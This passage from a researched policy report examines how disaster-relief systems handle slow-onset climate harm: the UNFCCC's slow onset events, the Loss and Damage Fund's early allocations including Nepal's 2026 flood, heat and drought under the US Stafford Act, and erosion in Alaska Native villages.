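The fund also addresses moral hazard more directly. It pays only for non-insurable damage, and the Commission may reject or reduce a member state's application if the EU's Court of Justice has found that the state failed to implement disaster prevention law directly linked to an earlier disaster of the same kind. Conditions like these could apply equally to slow harm. Moral hazard is a valid concern, but it is a better reason to attach conditions to aid than to require an event.

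### Time-limited powers

An emergency declaration may let officials order evacuations, take over property or skip normal purchasing rules. People accept such powers more readily if they expect them to end, and with a flood, everyone has a rough idea of when that should be. There is no such guide for a standing condition, meaning continuing harm with no discrete start or end and no single incident. A government that could declare an emergency over a long decline in rainfall might keep those powers for decades.

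An event trigger doesn't guarantee that emergency powers will end, because officials can extend them after a flood has receded. A fixed expiry date with a legislative vote on renewal limits the powers more directly, and it could work for an acute phase of a slow disaster, such as the months when a town's wells are dry. But repeated renewals could still make the powers permanent in practice. Of the arguments for event triggers, the need to limit emergency powers is the strongest for slow disasters, though it applies only to coercive powers. It doesn't justify withholding monitoring, planning or money. A law that releases these through the same declaration as coercive powers denies them to slow disasters, even though only the coercive powers need the safeguard.

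## Slow onset events in the UN climate negotiations

Relief laws mostly exclude slow harm because they require an event. In 2010, climate negotiators instead listed several kinds of slow harm that states should work on together and called them "slow onset events".

At their conference in Cancun, Mexico, the parties to the UN climate convention recognized a need to "understand and reduce loss and damage" from climate change, including the effects of "extreme weather events and slow onset events" (Decision 1/CP.16, paragraph 25). Loss and damage is roughly the harm that mitigation and adaptation have not prevented. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that states have never formally agreed on a definition.

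### The Cancun list

A footnote to the decision gives eight examples of slow onset events: rising temperatures, sea level rise, ocean acidification, glacial retreat and related impacts, salinization (the build-up of salt in soil and water), land and forest degradation, desertification, and loss of biodiversity. The wording allows for other examples, but climate bodies were still using the same eight in 2025.

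The UNFCCC's list of slow onset events omits drought, although UNDRR counts it as slow-onset. *Slow onset events* (2012), a technical paper that the parties requested from the UNFCCC secretariat, treats drought as an extreme weather event that is "closely linked to slow onset, incremental climatic change". A farmer's losses in a long drought could therefore fall under either heading. The drought looks like extreme weather if the land recovers when the rain returns, but if the soil blows away and nothing grows back, the farmer could cite desertification or land degradation, which are both on the list.

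Several items on the list also cause others. Higher temperatures raise sea level by melting glaciers and expanding seawater. Higher seas push salt into soils and aquifers, and they reduce biodiversity by eroding mangroves and drowning fish habitat. Ocean acidification is a partial exception, since it comes mainly from carbon dioxide dissolving in the water and would occur even without warming. These links don't matter much in a statement of concern, but they would lead to double counting if losses were added up by item. A rice field that turns salty could be counted four times, under rising temperatures, sea-level rise, salinization and land degradation.

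### Events or processes

None of the eight slow onset events is an event in the ordinary sense, with a date and a boundary. In 2012 the secretariat used both "slow onset events" and "slow onset processes", and some researchers now use only the second term. Calling both sea-level rise and hurricanes "events" makes it harder for a later fund to cover one and ignore the other, but it can also lead officials to ask for a date that a slow process doesn't have.

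The technical paper's working definition of a slow onset event is broader than the list. Under this definition, a rapid onset event may be a single occurrence lasting hours or days, while a slow onset event can develop from small changes over many years or from "an increased frequency or intensity of recurring events". By the second criterion, a town that used to flood once a decade and now floods every year has suffered a slow onset event, even if each flood arrived within an afternoon. Much of the harm from climate change would then count as slow onset, and the category would do little to distinguish slow onset events from rapid onset ones.

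The secretariat also stressed that slow and rapid hazards interact, citing a study from Florida. The sea there rose gradually until it reached a critical level, and a single storm surge then turned upland forest and freshwater wetland into a landscape dominated by mangroves. An official who had to choose one cause could name the storm because it happened on a known date, but it would probably have done far less lasting damage at the old sea level.

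### Why insurance covers little of this

The UNFCCC concluded that vulnerable countries needed financial instruments suited to slow onset events, including for residual risk, the harm that remains after people have adapted. Ordinary insurance is a weak candidate, as a simple calculation shows. If a house worth $90,000 has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed by a storm, a fair premium is $900 a year, ignoring the insurer's costs. If rising seas are certain to destroy the house in 30 years, the owner would have to pay in about $3,000 a year, ignoring interest, to receive $90,000 at the end. The owner would be saving up the full value of the house, and the neighbours' premiums couldn't help cover it because their houses would be lost too.

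The timing of such losses is less certain than the example assumes. The UNFCCC considered slowly evolving risks more uncertain than rapid ones because they extend further into the future. An insurer could in principle cover the chance that the sea reaches a property ten years earlier than expected, as well as the extra damage storms cause when the sea is higher. The expected part of the loss would still fall on the owner, a government, or an outside donor.

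### Who wanted the category and who resisted it

Small island states had raised the problem long before Cancun. In 1991, during negotiations on the climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States. Industrialized countries would have funded the pool to compensate low-lying countries for losses from sea-level rise. Other governments did not accept the plan. In 2008 the alliance tried again with a mechanism that separated insurance for extreme weather from rehabilitation and compensation for gradual impacts such as rising seas.

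They reasoned that aid agencies already responded to cyclones, however inadequately, but no agency was responsible for paying a country for land that disappears over fifty years. Adaptation funds could not fully meet the need either, because some land will be lost whatever people do.

Developed countries objected less to the list of slow onset events than to the liability it might create. If emissions raise sea levels and land is lost as a result, a payment to the landowner looks much like damages owed by the emitter. Hindustan Times' *First tranche of Loss and Damage fund ready to be disbursed* describes wealthier nations' worry that a fund could become a form of "compensation" for their share of emissions. These countries therefore tended to accept slow onset events as a subject for study and cooperation while resisting any duty to pay.

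The Warsaw International Mechanism, which the parties created in 2013, fits that pattern. Its mandate covers both extreme and slow onset events, and its tasks are to improve knowledge, coordinate the bodies involved, and promote action and support. It had no fund of its own. Its executive committee made slow onset events one of five workstreams and set up an expert group to help. The committee has since produced technical guidance, including a guide to sea-level rise in 2025. This guidance is useful to planners but doesn't provide funding.

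In Article 8 of the Paris Agreement (2015), states recognized the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing" loss and damage. They listed slow onset events as one possible area of cooperation and events that may cause irreversible and permanent loss as another. In return, developed countries, above all the United States, obtained a sentence in the accompanying decision stating that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". This limits what a state can claim under Article 8, but lawyers still disagree about whether other international law creates a duty to pay.

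### Two links in the chain of cause

Anyone who wants to hold emitters responsible has to show that emissions made the hazard worse and that the hazard caused a particular loss. For sea-level rise, the evidence for the first link is strong. Physicists understand why warm water expands and ice melts, and no rival explanation accounts for the global rise. The evidence for the second link is often weaker. The UNFCCC distinguishes global sea-level rise from relative sea-level rise, which also depends on whether the land is sinking. If the sea rises 10 millimetres a year relative to a delta city, 4 from the ocean rising and 6 from the land sinking as residents pump out groundwater, climate change accounts for 40 percent of the relative rise, but a street may flood only because both are happening.

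After a sudden disaster, it is often easy to tell which losses the hazard caused but harder to tell whether climate change contributed. On 26 August 2026 an avalanche of ice and rock sent a huge flood down the Bhote Koshi river in Nepal, killing more than 1,400 people and leaving over 5,000 missing, according to Khaleej Times' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026). The losses clearly came from the flood, but The Straits Times' *Nepal’s request for flood payout tests new climate aid system* described the role of climate change as not yet fully established when Nepal asked for help. Thawing permafrost and retreating glaciers make Himalayan slopes less stable, so the disaster may well have been a slow process that ended in a sudden event.

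The loss and damage fund set money aside for Nepal even though the link between emissions and the avalanche was uncertain. Its mandate covers harm "associated with" climate change, so no one has to calculate climate change's share of the harm. That wording ought to help the delta city too. If donors can accept that uncertainty in Nepal, they have little reason to demand an exact division of the city's losses between sea level rise and groundwater pumping.

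### What the fund's start-up plan offers

States agreed to create the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD) at their 2022 conference in Egypt, and a year later in Dubai they agreed on how it should operate. Developing countries hold most of the seats on its board, and the World Bank hosts its secretariat. The fund's mandate explicitly includes slow onset events, as the FRLD's *Overview of the Barbados Implementation Modalities* (2026) confirms.

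The mandate gives slow onset and extreme weather events equal standing, but the secretariat's plans do not treat them equally. FRLD's *Proposal for the start-up phase* (2025), which the secretariat wrote for the board, describes extreme weather events as "single and discrete occurrences" such as hurricanes, floods and heatwaves, and slow onset events as the eight listed in Cancun. Neither list includes drought, and a three-year drought is hard to describe as single and discrete.

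The secretariat proposed rapid budget support for extreme weather events only. A country and the fund would agree on conditions in advance, and once an event met them, the money would go straight to the national treasury. The trustee would commit the full amount at the outset so that nobody could spend it on other needs before an event occurred. For slow onset events, countries would apply for multi-year programmes divided into phases. The difference was plainer in an earlier set of proposals, which paired rapid payments for extreme events with "preparing modalities" for slow ones.

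There is a good case for this division, because a government whose bridges have just washed away needs cash within days, while one that is losing a coastline can usually take six months to write a sound plan. Phases also suit a gradual hazard, because planners can adjust their plans as they learn how fast the shore is retreating. Each new payment would depend on finishing the previous phase rather than on an event, which makes the proposal better suited to slow harm than most disaster laws.

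When the fund opened, it relied mainly on ordinary project applications. In Down To Earth's *'We cannot accept another slow, bureaucratic climate fund'*, a critic from the Philippines complained that approval would take several months at best. The critic conceded that people can anticipate some slow-onset losses, so the complaint applies mostly to floods and storms. Mwale, Gaulin and White (2026) report in *From Plans to Action* that the board later let countries receive money directly through their national budgets. The board still had no standing procedure for rapid payments when the flood hit Nepal.

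### The first call and the first money set aside

The first call for requests offered grants of $5 million to $20 million from a total of $250 million, with six months to apply from December 2025, according to News Ghana's *Loss and Damage Fund Approves US$250 Million for Climate-Hit Nations*. By July 2026, 119 countries had submitted 176 requests worth about $2.8 billion, and the board raised the total to $342 million (FRLD, 2026). Campaigners quoted in Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) calculated that the larger total would cover 12 percent of the demand, or about 22 requests.

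By then the secretariat had finished processing four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, totaling $77.4 million, but the board did not consider them. Hong (2026), in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role*, reports that the board instead asked for a "starter package" of requests for its meeting of 15–18 December 2026 and allocated $92 million to the package. At the average request of $15.9 million, that would pay for fewer than six projects.

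So the board had approved no requests by the time the next climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, and the slow-onset share of approvals could not be calculated. The share among the 176 requests is also unclear. In July the board asked the secretariat to break them down by region, country group, thematic area, stage of review and type of applicant. It did not list speed of onset, although it left room for other information. Press reports mention a $20 million request from Jamaica for sturdier water infrastructure after Hurricane Melissa and one from Pakistan concerning flash floods, but these two are little evidence of what the other 174 cover.

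The first money the Loss and Damage Fund's board set aside for any country followed a sudden disaster. Nepal wrote to the fund within a week of the August flood, and on 22 October the board held its first extraordinary meeting and earmarked $20 million. Fees added $1.6 million, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*. Nepal still had to submit a full proposal, and the sum was less than 0.5 percent of the government's $4.78 billion estimate for reconstruction.

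The board's co-chairs did not want to turn the exception into a rule. "We are not an emergency response fund," Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez said in Agence France-Presse's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). But Lowy Institute's *Nepal's floods will test whether loss and damage funds can actually work* notes that the fund's governing instrument allows it to pay immediately after extreme weather. The board's position is therefore a choice about priorities that it could change.

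At COP31 several developing countries pushed for rapid payments. An early draft would have asked the board to prioritize them and to consider "indicators and triggers" for releasing them after a "climate-related extreme event". According to *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026), published by an advocacy group that favours developing countries, the co-chairs removed the passage because the parties disagreed too widely. The EU said that singling out rapid payments would micromanage the board. The final text only encourages the board to draw on its experience, including its response to Nepal, when it designs its long-term rules.

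Even the deleted draft would not have helped a sinking coast, because it tied the triggers to an extreme event. Developing countries had fought for decades to have slow onset events recognized, but for rapid payments they asked for a better event trigger. Their request is understandable, given that thousands of people were dead or missing in Nepal.

### Paying for land that is gone

Permanent loss of land is the hardest case for the fund's approach. If the sea permanently took enough of a delta community's fields to cut its people's income by $3 million a year, it would take an investment of $100 million, at a real return of 3 percent, to replace that income indefinitely. The fund's largest grant is $20 million. The grant would yield $600,000 a year, a fifth of the loss, if the rules allowed it to be invested on the same terms. It would provide $5 million a year if it were spent over four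 years, the period in Nepal's request, but no income after that.

A country can submit more than one request, so the cap is not absolute. The potential costs still far exceed the fund. One study cited by UNFCCC estimated that with one metre of sea level rise, rebuilding Caribbean tourist resorts would cost an average of up to 28 percent of GDP by 2080.

A project can pay for some useful responses to lost land. It could buy fields further inland, move a village before the water reaches it, train farmers for other work, move graves, or record a place's history while people still live there. These measures all have a budget and an end date, and none requires a triggering event. But they would help the community with the consequences of its loss without paying it for the land itself. FRLD's proposal counts territory as a non-economic loss, meaning the loss of something not commonly traded in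 markets, so there is often no price on which to base a payment. States could agree on a rate per hectare, but that would be close to the compensation that small island states proposed in 1991 and would meet the same resistance.

Another difficulty is separating loss and damage from adaptation, a line the Lowy Institute calls fluid. After a hurricane, rebuilding a road is a response to loss, and raising the next road is adaptation. A sea wall on an eroding shore does both, because some land has already gone and more will go next year. A loss and damage fund with requests worth eight times its budget has an obvious reason to refer applicants to an adaptation fund, which may have a reason to refer them back.

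A permanent loss also calls for income that a government can count on. Donors have pledged $822 million to the fund and had paid in about $485 million by September 2026, according to The Straits Times. The board plans to start a formal fundraising round in 2027. At COP31, developing countries wanted the parties to stress the need for adequate and predictable money, but Hong reports that the final text does not do so.

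The fund could therefore help a few communities relocate or find other livelihoods, but it could not replace what they have permanently lost. Longer programmes would help, and so would reserving part of the budget for slow onset events. The fund already promises at least half of its start-up money to small island states and the least developed countries. This will benefit some places that are losing land, but the money is allocated by type of country rather than type of harm. A separate reserve could hold back money from people who have just lost their homes in a flood. A small one is probably still worthwhile, because a government can request an extraordinary board meeting in the week after a flood but has no obvious time to request one for a coast that loses a few metres every year.

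## Drought and extreme heat under the US Stafford Act

The Stafford Act, the US disaster relief law, names drought as a possible major disaster, although climate negotiators left it off their list of slow onset events. The Act does not name extreme heat. This difference in wording has had limited practical effect, because drought seldom leads to a declaration and no president has ever declared a major disaster for heat.

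### From request to declaration

A president can declare either an emergency or a major disaster. *Stafford Act Declarations for Extreme Heat* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives the definitions of both. An emergency is "any occasion or instance" in which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health, or "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". A major disaster is "any natural catastrophe", or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, that in the president's judgment does enough damage to warrant federal assistance. The definition lists thirteen examples of natural catastrophes, including hurricanes, earthquakes, mudslides, snowstorms and drought. A much wider range of aid is available for a major disaster than for an emergency, for which the law generally limits aid to $5 million.

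After a disaster such as a flood, local, state and federal officials normally inspect the damage together and estimate its cost. The governor, or the chief executive of a federally recognized tribe, then asks the president for a declaration and affirms that the disaster is more than state and local governments can handle. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews the request and makes a recommendation, but the president alone decides and does not have to follow FEMA's advice. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents took less than two weeks on average to grant a request, according to WTOP News' *Trump approves disaster requests for at least 7 states* (2026). The average rose to about three weeks over the past decade, and by September 2025 approvals were taking more than a month.

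When a state asks for help with public costs, FEMA bases its recommendation on factors listed in its regulations: the estimated cost of assistance, insurance, other federal aid, severe local effects, earlier work to reduce the risk, and other recent disasters. Cost usually matters most. FEMA compares it with a statewide threshold that started at $1 per resident and rises with inflation. In *Extreme Heat* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, Texas officials put their state's threshold at $54 million. Washington's was $14 million and Arizona's about $13.5 million. All three are a little under $2 per resident.

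A major disaster declaration can make three main kinds of aid available. Public Assistance reimburses governments and some nonprofits for clearing debris, protecting people and repairing public infrastructure. Individual Assistance helps households with needs they cannot meet in other ways. Hazard mitigation grants pay for work that reduces future losses, and a state can spend them on a hazard other than the one that led to the declaration.

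### The requests for heat

In the summer of 1980, the governor of Missouri twice requested federal help with heat and drought, during a heatwave that killed about 400 people. The governor of Illinois made one request in 1995, after a heatwave in Chicago that killed more than 700 people by later estimates. In 2022 the governor of California requested help with a "heat dome", a mass of hot air that stays over a region, and with the wildfires that accompanied it. The state later counted 395 heat deaths in ten days. The law professor Rob Verchick cites this figure in *Killer Heat* (2026) to argue that FEMA neglects the deadliest kind of weather.

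Presidents refused all of these requests, and California also lost its appeal. Each time, FEMA explained that the "severity and magnitude" of the incident did not warrant a declaration. In California's case, it added that wildfires had caused the damage the state wanted aid for, and that its precedent was to evaluate "discrete events and impacts, not seasonal or general atmospheric conditions". FEMA therefore does not count California's request as a heat request, and GAO lists only the three from Missouri and Illinois.

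The point about wildfires is reasonable if most of the claimed damage was fire damage, but the point about atmospheric conditions is weaker. California's heat dome lasted from 31 August to 9 September, so its dates were as clear as those of many storms. Hurricanes also have a season and depend on general atmospheric conditions, but nobody treats that as a reason to refuse hurricane aid.

The precedent is a greater obstacle in Arizona, where dangerous heat can last for months. A major disaster declaration must specify when the incident began and ended, and state and county officials told GAO that their heat was too chronic to meet this requirement. In 2023 the governor declared a state emergency after 31 straight days of excessive heat warnings, but under a different baseline the emergency could have been a week or a whole summer long. Seattle officials had the opposite problem, because heatwaves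 there usually end within days and federal supplies might arrive too late.

### Why deaths count for little

In its 1995 request, Illinois attributed more than 450 deaths wholly or partly to the heat, but FEMA reported only $2.3 million in costs that Public Assistance might cover. At $1 per resident, the threshold for a state of about 11.4 million people would have been $11.4 million, nearly five times as much. The cost total counts expenses such as repairing a washed-out bridge, so a heat death adds almost nothing to it unless a government spent money trying to prevent the death.

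When FEMA evaluates requests for Individual Assistance, the principal factors are the state's finances and uninsured property losses, but it also considers casualties, the kinds of people affected, and unemployment. FEMA officials told GAO that no past heatwave had done enough harm to health or property to exceed a state's or tribe's ability to respond. Governors also have trouble proving the toll in time, because complete counts of heat deaths can take a year or more.

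A good argument for FEMA's approach is that federal relief is supposed to supplement state budgets, and a state can pay a $2.3 million bill, however many people died. By that reasoning, people in Chicago did not die for lack of federal money, and sending some afterwards would not have saved them.

A state's bill can be low because it coped easily or because it did very little. If a cooling centre cost Arizona $5,000 a day, the state would have to keep 270 of them open for ten days to reach its $13.5 million threshold on cooling centres alone. It would also have to find the money first, because Public Assistance mostly reimburses spending, and a poorer government may not be able to. During Arizona's long heatwave in 2023, one tribe put some of its most vulnerable members in Tucson hotels for a week but could not afford to shelter all of them. The hotel bills would count as evidence of need,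 but they would not reflect the needs of those who stayed in hot homes.

FEMA pays for protection from heat when another hazard has already led to a declaration. Hurricane Beryl left more than a million Houston residents without power for over a week in July 2024, and a heatwave followed. Local cooling centres received 63,700 visitors. FEMA helped distribute several million litres of water and confirmed that the centres' operating costs were eligible for reimbursement. The heat would have been just as dangerous if an overloaded grid had failed without a hurricane, but Texas would then have needed a declaration on other grounds. A blackout can lead to one. George W. Bush declared emergencies in several states after the blackout of August 2003, which some attributed partly to air conditioning, although in that case officials could identify the moment when the power went out.

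### Why naming drought has not been enough

The Stafford Act lists drought as a major disaster, as advocates want it to do for heat, but a governor who requests a declaration for drought still has to pass the tests of cost and time. Drought damages crops, herds and wells much more than public buildings, so it creates few repair bills that Public Assistance covers. Farmers usually turn to separate agricultural programs. Some of the cost to towns, such as trucking in water or drilling a deeper well, could count as emergency spending, but it tends to build up over several budget years. The governor also has to choose an incident period, and one long enough to include most of the cost makes the drought look like a problem that the legislature had time to budget for.

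These obstacles affect slow hazards in general. The Congressional Research Service finds that most declarations have been for sudden hazards that damaged structures, and suggests this may be partly because FEMA's regulations focus on uninsured costs over a specific period. The failure of Missouri's two requests in 1980, which included drought as well as heat, is consistent with that explanation. But two requests are weak evidence, and they might also have failed if a hazard had done the same damage in a day.

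Emergency declarations could suit slow hazards better. The 1974 version of the law also listed drought among possible emergencies, and presidents interpreted the category broadly. At Love Canal, in New York, a company had covered an old chemical dump with earth, and about 100 homes and a school were later built on the site. In 1978, 25 years after the dumping stopped, record rainfall exposed waste drums and brought chemicals into yards and basements. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency that August, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). The contamination had built up over decades, but the rain gave officials a specific occasion to act.

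That declaration and another for Cuban refugees in 1980 led to a dispute over whether disaster law covered harm that was not natural. Congress later limited major disasters mostly to natural catastrophes but kept a broad definition of an emergency. A threat to public health is enough to meet that definition, even without physical damage. According to GAO, no state or tribe has ever requested an emergency declaration for heat. The usual $5 million limit may deter governors, but it is more than twice the $2.3 million that FEMA found in Illinois in 1995. An emergency request before a forecast heatwave would at least test whether presidents object to the cost of heat or to the hazard.

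### Whether the text has to change

Several members of Congress want to add extreme heat to the definition of a major disaster. Ruben Gallego, then a Democratic representative from Arizona, introduced a bill in 2023 that stalled in committee. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada introduced another in 2024, which passed a Senate committee before a Republican senator blocked it. The two tried again in 2025 with Representative Sylvia Garcia of Texas and a Republican co-sponsor, Mike Lawler of New York. Rosen argued that federal policy ignores the health risks of heat and said more than 500 people had died from it in one Nevada county the year before, as reported in CBS News' *The June heat dome broke records* (2025).

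In June 2024 a coalition led by the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, petitioned FEMA to issue a regulation recognizing extreme heat and wildfire smoke as major disasters. The coalition agreed that Congress had already written the law broadly enough. Jean Su, one of the center's lawyers, told Bloomberg Law that the problem was "a practice issue on FEMA's end". The petition therefore differs from the bills more than it seems to, since it asks FEMA to commit in writing to a power it already has.

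FEMA officials mostly agree that the Stafford Act already allows a disaster declaration for extreme heat. Deanne Criswell, who led the agency under Joe Biden, testified in 2023 that the Act did not need amending and that a governor could request a declaration if heat exceeded the state's capacity. Agency officials also told GAO that heat could count as a natural catastrophe because the Act's list of hazards is not exclusive. But a senior official added that FEMA was unlikely to recommend a declaration for heat "absent extraordinary circumstances".

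Verchick reads the statute as Criswell does, but argues that serious heatwaves should easily qualify because the Act emphasizes how badly a community needs help. Criswell doubts that a declaration would offer what heat victims need. "What damaged infrastructure do you have from an extreme heat situation?" she asked CBS News. She would rather use mitigation grants to pay for shade, air conditioning and cooling centres in advance.

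Criswell and Verchick have the better legal argument, because the word "including" makes the listed catastrophes examples rather than a complete list. An amendment could still help. It would prevent a future FEMA from claiming that the law excludes heat, and it might encourage more governors to apply. Hannah Perls, a Harvard lawyer who studies disaster aid, expected FEMA to resist a larger role unless Congress clearly required one. But the experience with drought suggests that naming heat would achieve little if FEMA kept the same tests of cost and time. A more useful bill would also specify how much weight FEMA should give to deaths and illness.

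### What Covid-19 and snow show

Covid-19 is the clearest evidence that the Act's list of hazards does not bind presidents. The Act does not mention disease, yet Donald Trump declared 57 major disasters for the pandemic, covering every state, five territories, Washington, D.C., and the Seminole Tribe of Florida. The virus damaged no buildings, and nobody knew when the pandemic would end when he signed the declarations. Verchick points out that the declarations were meant to meet people's needs, with testing sites and medical equipment, rather than repair property.

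The pandemic declarations show that a major disaster does not require a listed hazard or broken infrastructure. They are weaker evidence that cost is unimportant, because the pandemic forced every state to spend heavily at the same time. It also put far more political pressure on the president than a heatwave in one state is likely to create.

FEMA distinguishes severe winter storms, which cause substantial physical damage, from snowstorms, which need not. A snowstorm can qualify for federal aid if the snowfall is at or near a record and overwhelms the state's capability. The aid covers work such as ploughing roads, rescuing drivers and sheltering people without heating. FEMA could write a similar rule for heat, based on local temperature records and the cost of cooling centres, water and door-to-door checks. Heatwaves would still be less likely to qualify, because a city can spend little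 during a heatwave even while residents die, whereas it has to plough its streets after a blizzard, which quickly becomes expensive.

A heat rule would also need a good indicator. The federal heat strategy published in 2024 named no lead agency for heat response and no threshold for federal involvement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Federal Assistance for Extreme Heat* (2025). A single national temperature would not work. Houston activates its heat plan at 103°F, while FEMA's regional officials said that Alaskans can begin to suffer at much lower temperatures. The National Weather Service's HeatRisk index, which runs from 0 to 4, partly addresses this problem by accounting for how unusual the heat is for the place and time of year. Between 2018 and 2024, forecasts reached level 3 at least once in 97 percent of counties in the contiguous United States. Zapata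 County, Texas, had 92 such days in 2023 alone, so a trigger at level 3 would be close to a standing subsidy for south Texas. Level 4, which indicates rare or long-lasting heat with little relief overnight, would be a more plausible initial trigger.

A better rule would not guarantee a declaration. According to Governor Kathy Hochul in EIN Presswire's *Appealing New York’s Request for Disaster Relief* (2026), FEMA denied New York's request for aid after a February 2026 blizzard, although it had validated $79.03 million in damage by the time it stopped checking claims, about twice the state's threshold of $39.2 million. She says the denial, issued on 2 July, stated only that federal help was "not warranted". Hochul had an interest in presenting a strong case, but if her figures are right, a state can name a listed hazard, give its exact dates, have about twice the required damage, and still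 be denied. An Associated Press analysis summarized in ABC15's *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) found that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states. That pattern does not explain any single refusal, but it shows the risk of relying on discretion to fill gaps in the law.

### Paying for prevention instead

Criswell's preference for mitigation grants makes sense, because shade and air conditioning save lives only if they are in place before the heat arrives. NRDC (2025), an environmental advocacy group, found the declaration process poorly suited to heat because it focuses on widespread infrastructure damage rather than on preventing illness and death. Many of the local officials GAO interviewed agreed, and some stressed that small communities need money before a heatwave because they cannot wait for reimbursement.

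So far, however, the grants have funded very little work on heat. GAO examined 1,235 projects from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 under Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), FEMA's main competitive program for reducing risk before disasters. Only four projects were primarily about heat. They received about $963,000 of the $1.01 billion, or about 0.1 percent, and all four were for planning or outreach rather than construction. Applicants had to show that a project's benefits exceeded its costs, which is hard without reliable figures for the illnesses and deaths it would prevent.

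FEMA has since removed some of the remaining options. In April 2025 it announced the end of BRIC, although officials later said they were considering revising the program instead. Under a guide FEMA released in August, a building retrofit is no longer eligible if its main benefit is protection from heat. It can still qualify if heat protection is a secondary benefit, so applicants have an incentive to describe air-conditioning projects as something else.

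States can also spend mitigation money on heat when it follows a declaration for another hazard, provided that their plans cover heat. This links heat funding to a state's record of floods, fires and storms, so a city's chance of getting federal money for shade may depend on a flood elsewhere in the state. California received 25 disaster declarations between 2011 and 2024, the most of any state, while Nevada has had relatively few despite its dangerous heat.

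An internal FEMA paper had found that the agency's decision-making tools did not suit the slow onset of extreme heat and that this limited its analysis of declaration requests. GAO recommended that FEMA evaluate its role in heat, collect better evidence of benefits, develop model projects, and set a timetable for adding heat measures to its cost-benefit tools. FEMA accepted the first three recommendations and rejected the timetable. It planned to finish its evaluation by 31 August 2026, but GAO warned that the steps FEMA described might not fully address the problem.

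### Reform in 2026

Any change for heat now depends on a larger debate about how much disaster relief the federal government should provide. In May 2026, a council appointed by Trump recommended raising the damage threshold by more than 50 percent and changing how FEMA calculates it. The council found that 29 percent of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would not have met the new threshold, according to WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026). A 50 percent increase would raise Arizona's threshold from about $13.5 million to over $20 million. Heat already fails the cost test, and a higher threshold would make a declaration even harder to obtain. Supporters argue that the increase would save federal money and push states to prepare, which are sensible aims.

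The council also wanted to replace the population-based formula with predefined metrics, according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* (2026). States would receive direct payments within 30 days of a disaster instead of waiting for reimbursement. This could help with heat if the metrics included temperature or hospital admissions, since a state would no longer have to incur large costs first. If the metrics covered only wind, water and damaged buildings, heat would remain excluded, and drought probably would too.

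Many of the changes need legislation. A House committee passed a broad FEMA bill in 2025, but it had not received a floor vote by mid-July 2026 (Davidson 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). According to Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, the agency was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, and states were still unsure what aid they could count on. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, told GAO that it would wait for a confirmed administrator before rebuilding the agency's strategic plan (Inside Climate News, *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says*).

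The House bill would require the president to give governors a detailed justification for approving or denying a major disaster request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025*. The president would still make the final decision, but a governor denied aid for a drought or heatwave would learn whether the objection was to the cost, the dates or the hazard, and could then decide whether to submit a better-documented request.

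## Alaska Native villages losing land to erosion and thaw

Alaska has more than 200 Native villages, many of them on low coasts and riverbanks without road access. Some villages in western Alaska have lost land to erosion and thaw for decades, while others nearby lost most of their houses to a single storm in October 2025. The villages are similar in size, remoteness and building costs, which makes it easier to compare the federal disaster relief available after a sudden event with the relief available for gradual loss.

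### How the ground gives way

Much of western Alaska stands on permafrost, soil that stays frozen through the summer. Ice binds the silt and peat together, so when it melts, the surface sinks and the riverbanks weaken. Rivers and waves carry off the loose soil and expose more frozen ground, which then thaws.

Sea ice used to slow the erosion and thaw. Dustin Evon, who now coordinates climate planning for the village of Kwigillingok, grew up there in the 1990s, when the land was firm and the bay turned to slush early in the autumn freeze, which kept stormy seas off the meadows. Monet reports in *Who Pays When A Remote Alaska Village Can No Longer Stay?* that with less ice on the water, waves now soak the riverbanks and speed up the thaw. The hills Evon remembers have collapsed, and residents compare walking on the land to stepping onto a waterbed.

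The Yup'ik, the Indigenous people of this coast, call such a collapse *usteq*, which roughly means that the surface caves in. The word covers thaw, flooding and erosion acting together. An official who asks which of the three destroyed a house may find that all of them did.

### Three counts of threatened villages

GAO has published three counts of threatened villages, each using different criteria. GAO's *Alaska Native Villages* (2003) found that flooding and erosion affected 184 of 213 villages, or 86 percent, "to some extent". The 2009 count covered only the 31 villages that seemed most threatened. *GAO Reports Minimal Progress in Relocating Alaska Native Villages Threatened by Erosion* (2009), from Senator Lisa Murkowski's office, says 12 of these were pursuing or exploring full or partial relocation. The latest count, in GAO's *Alaska Native Issues* (2022), comes from a 2019 statewide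 assessment and includes more than 70 villages facing significant threats from erosion, flooding or thawing permafrost.

The count fell from 184 to 31 because the test was stricter, and later rose to 70 partly because a looser test also included thaw, so these figures don't form a trend.

### Newtok's request

Newtok stood on a bend of the Ninglick River and had 374 residents in 2016. River scour, thaw and storm surge were together bringing the river closer to the village by an average of nearly 70 feet a year, according to the Denali Commission's *Mertarvik Infrastructure Development Draft EIS* (2017), an environmental review by a federal agency that funds infrastructure in rural Alaska. The village had already lost its barge landing and its landfill. The commission expected it to lose its first houses in 2017 or 2018, and expected erosion to threaten the school, the water source and access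 to the airport by 2020. At that speed, a house 350 feet from the bank had about five years left, a more precise warning than most flood victims get.

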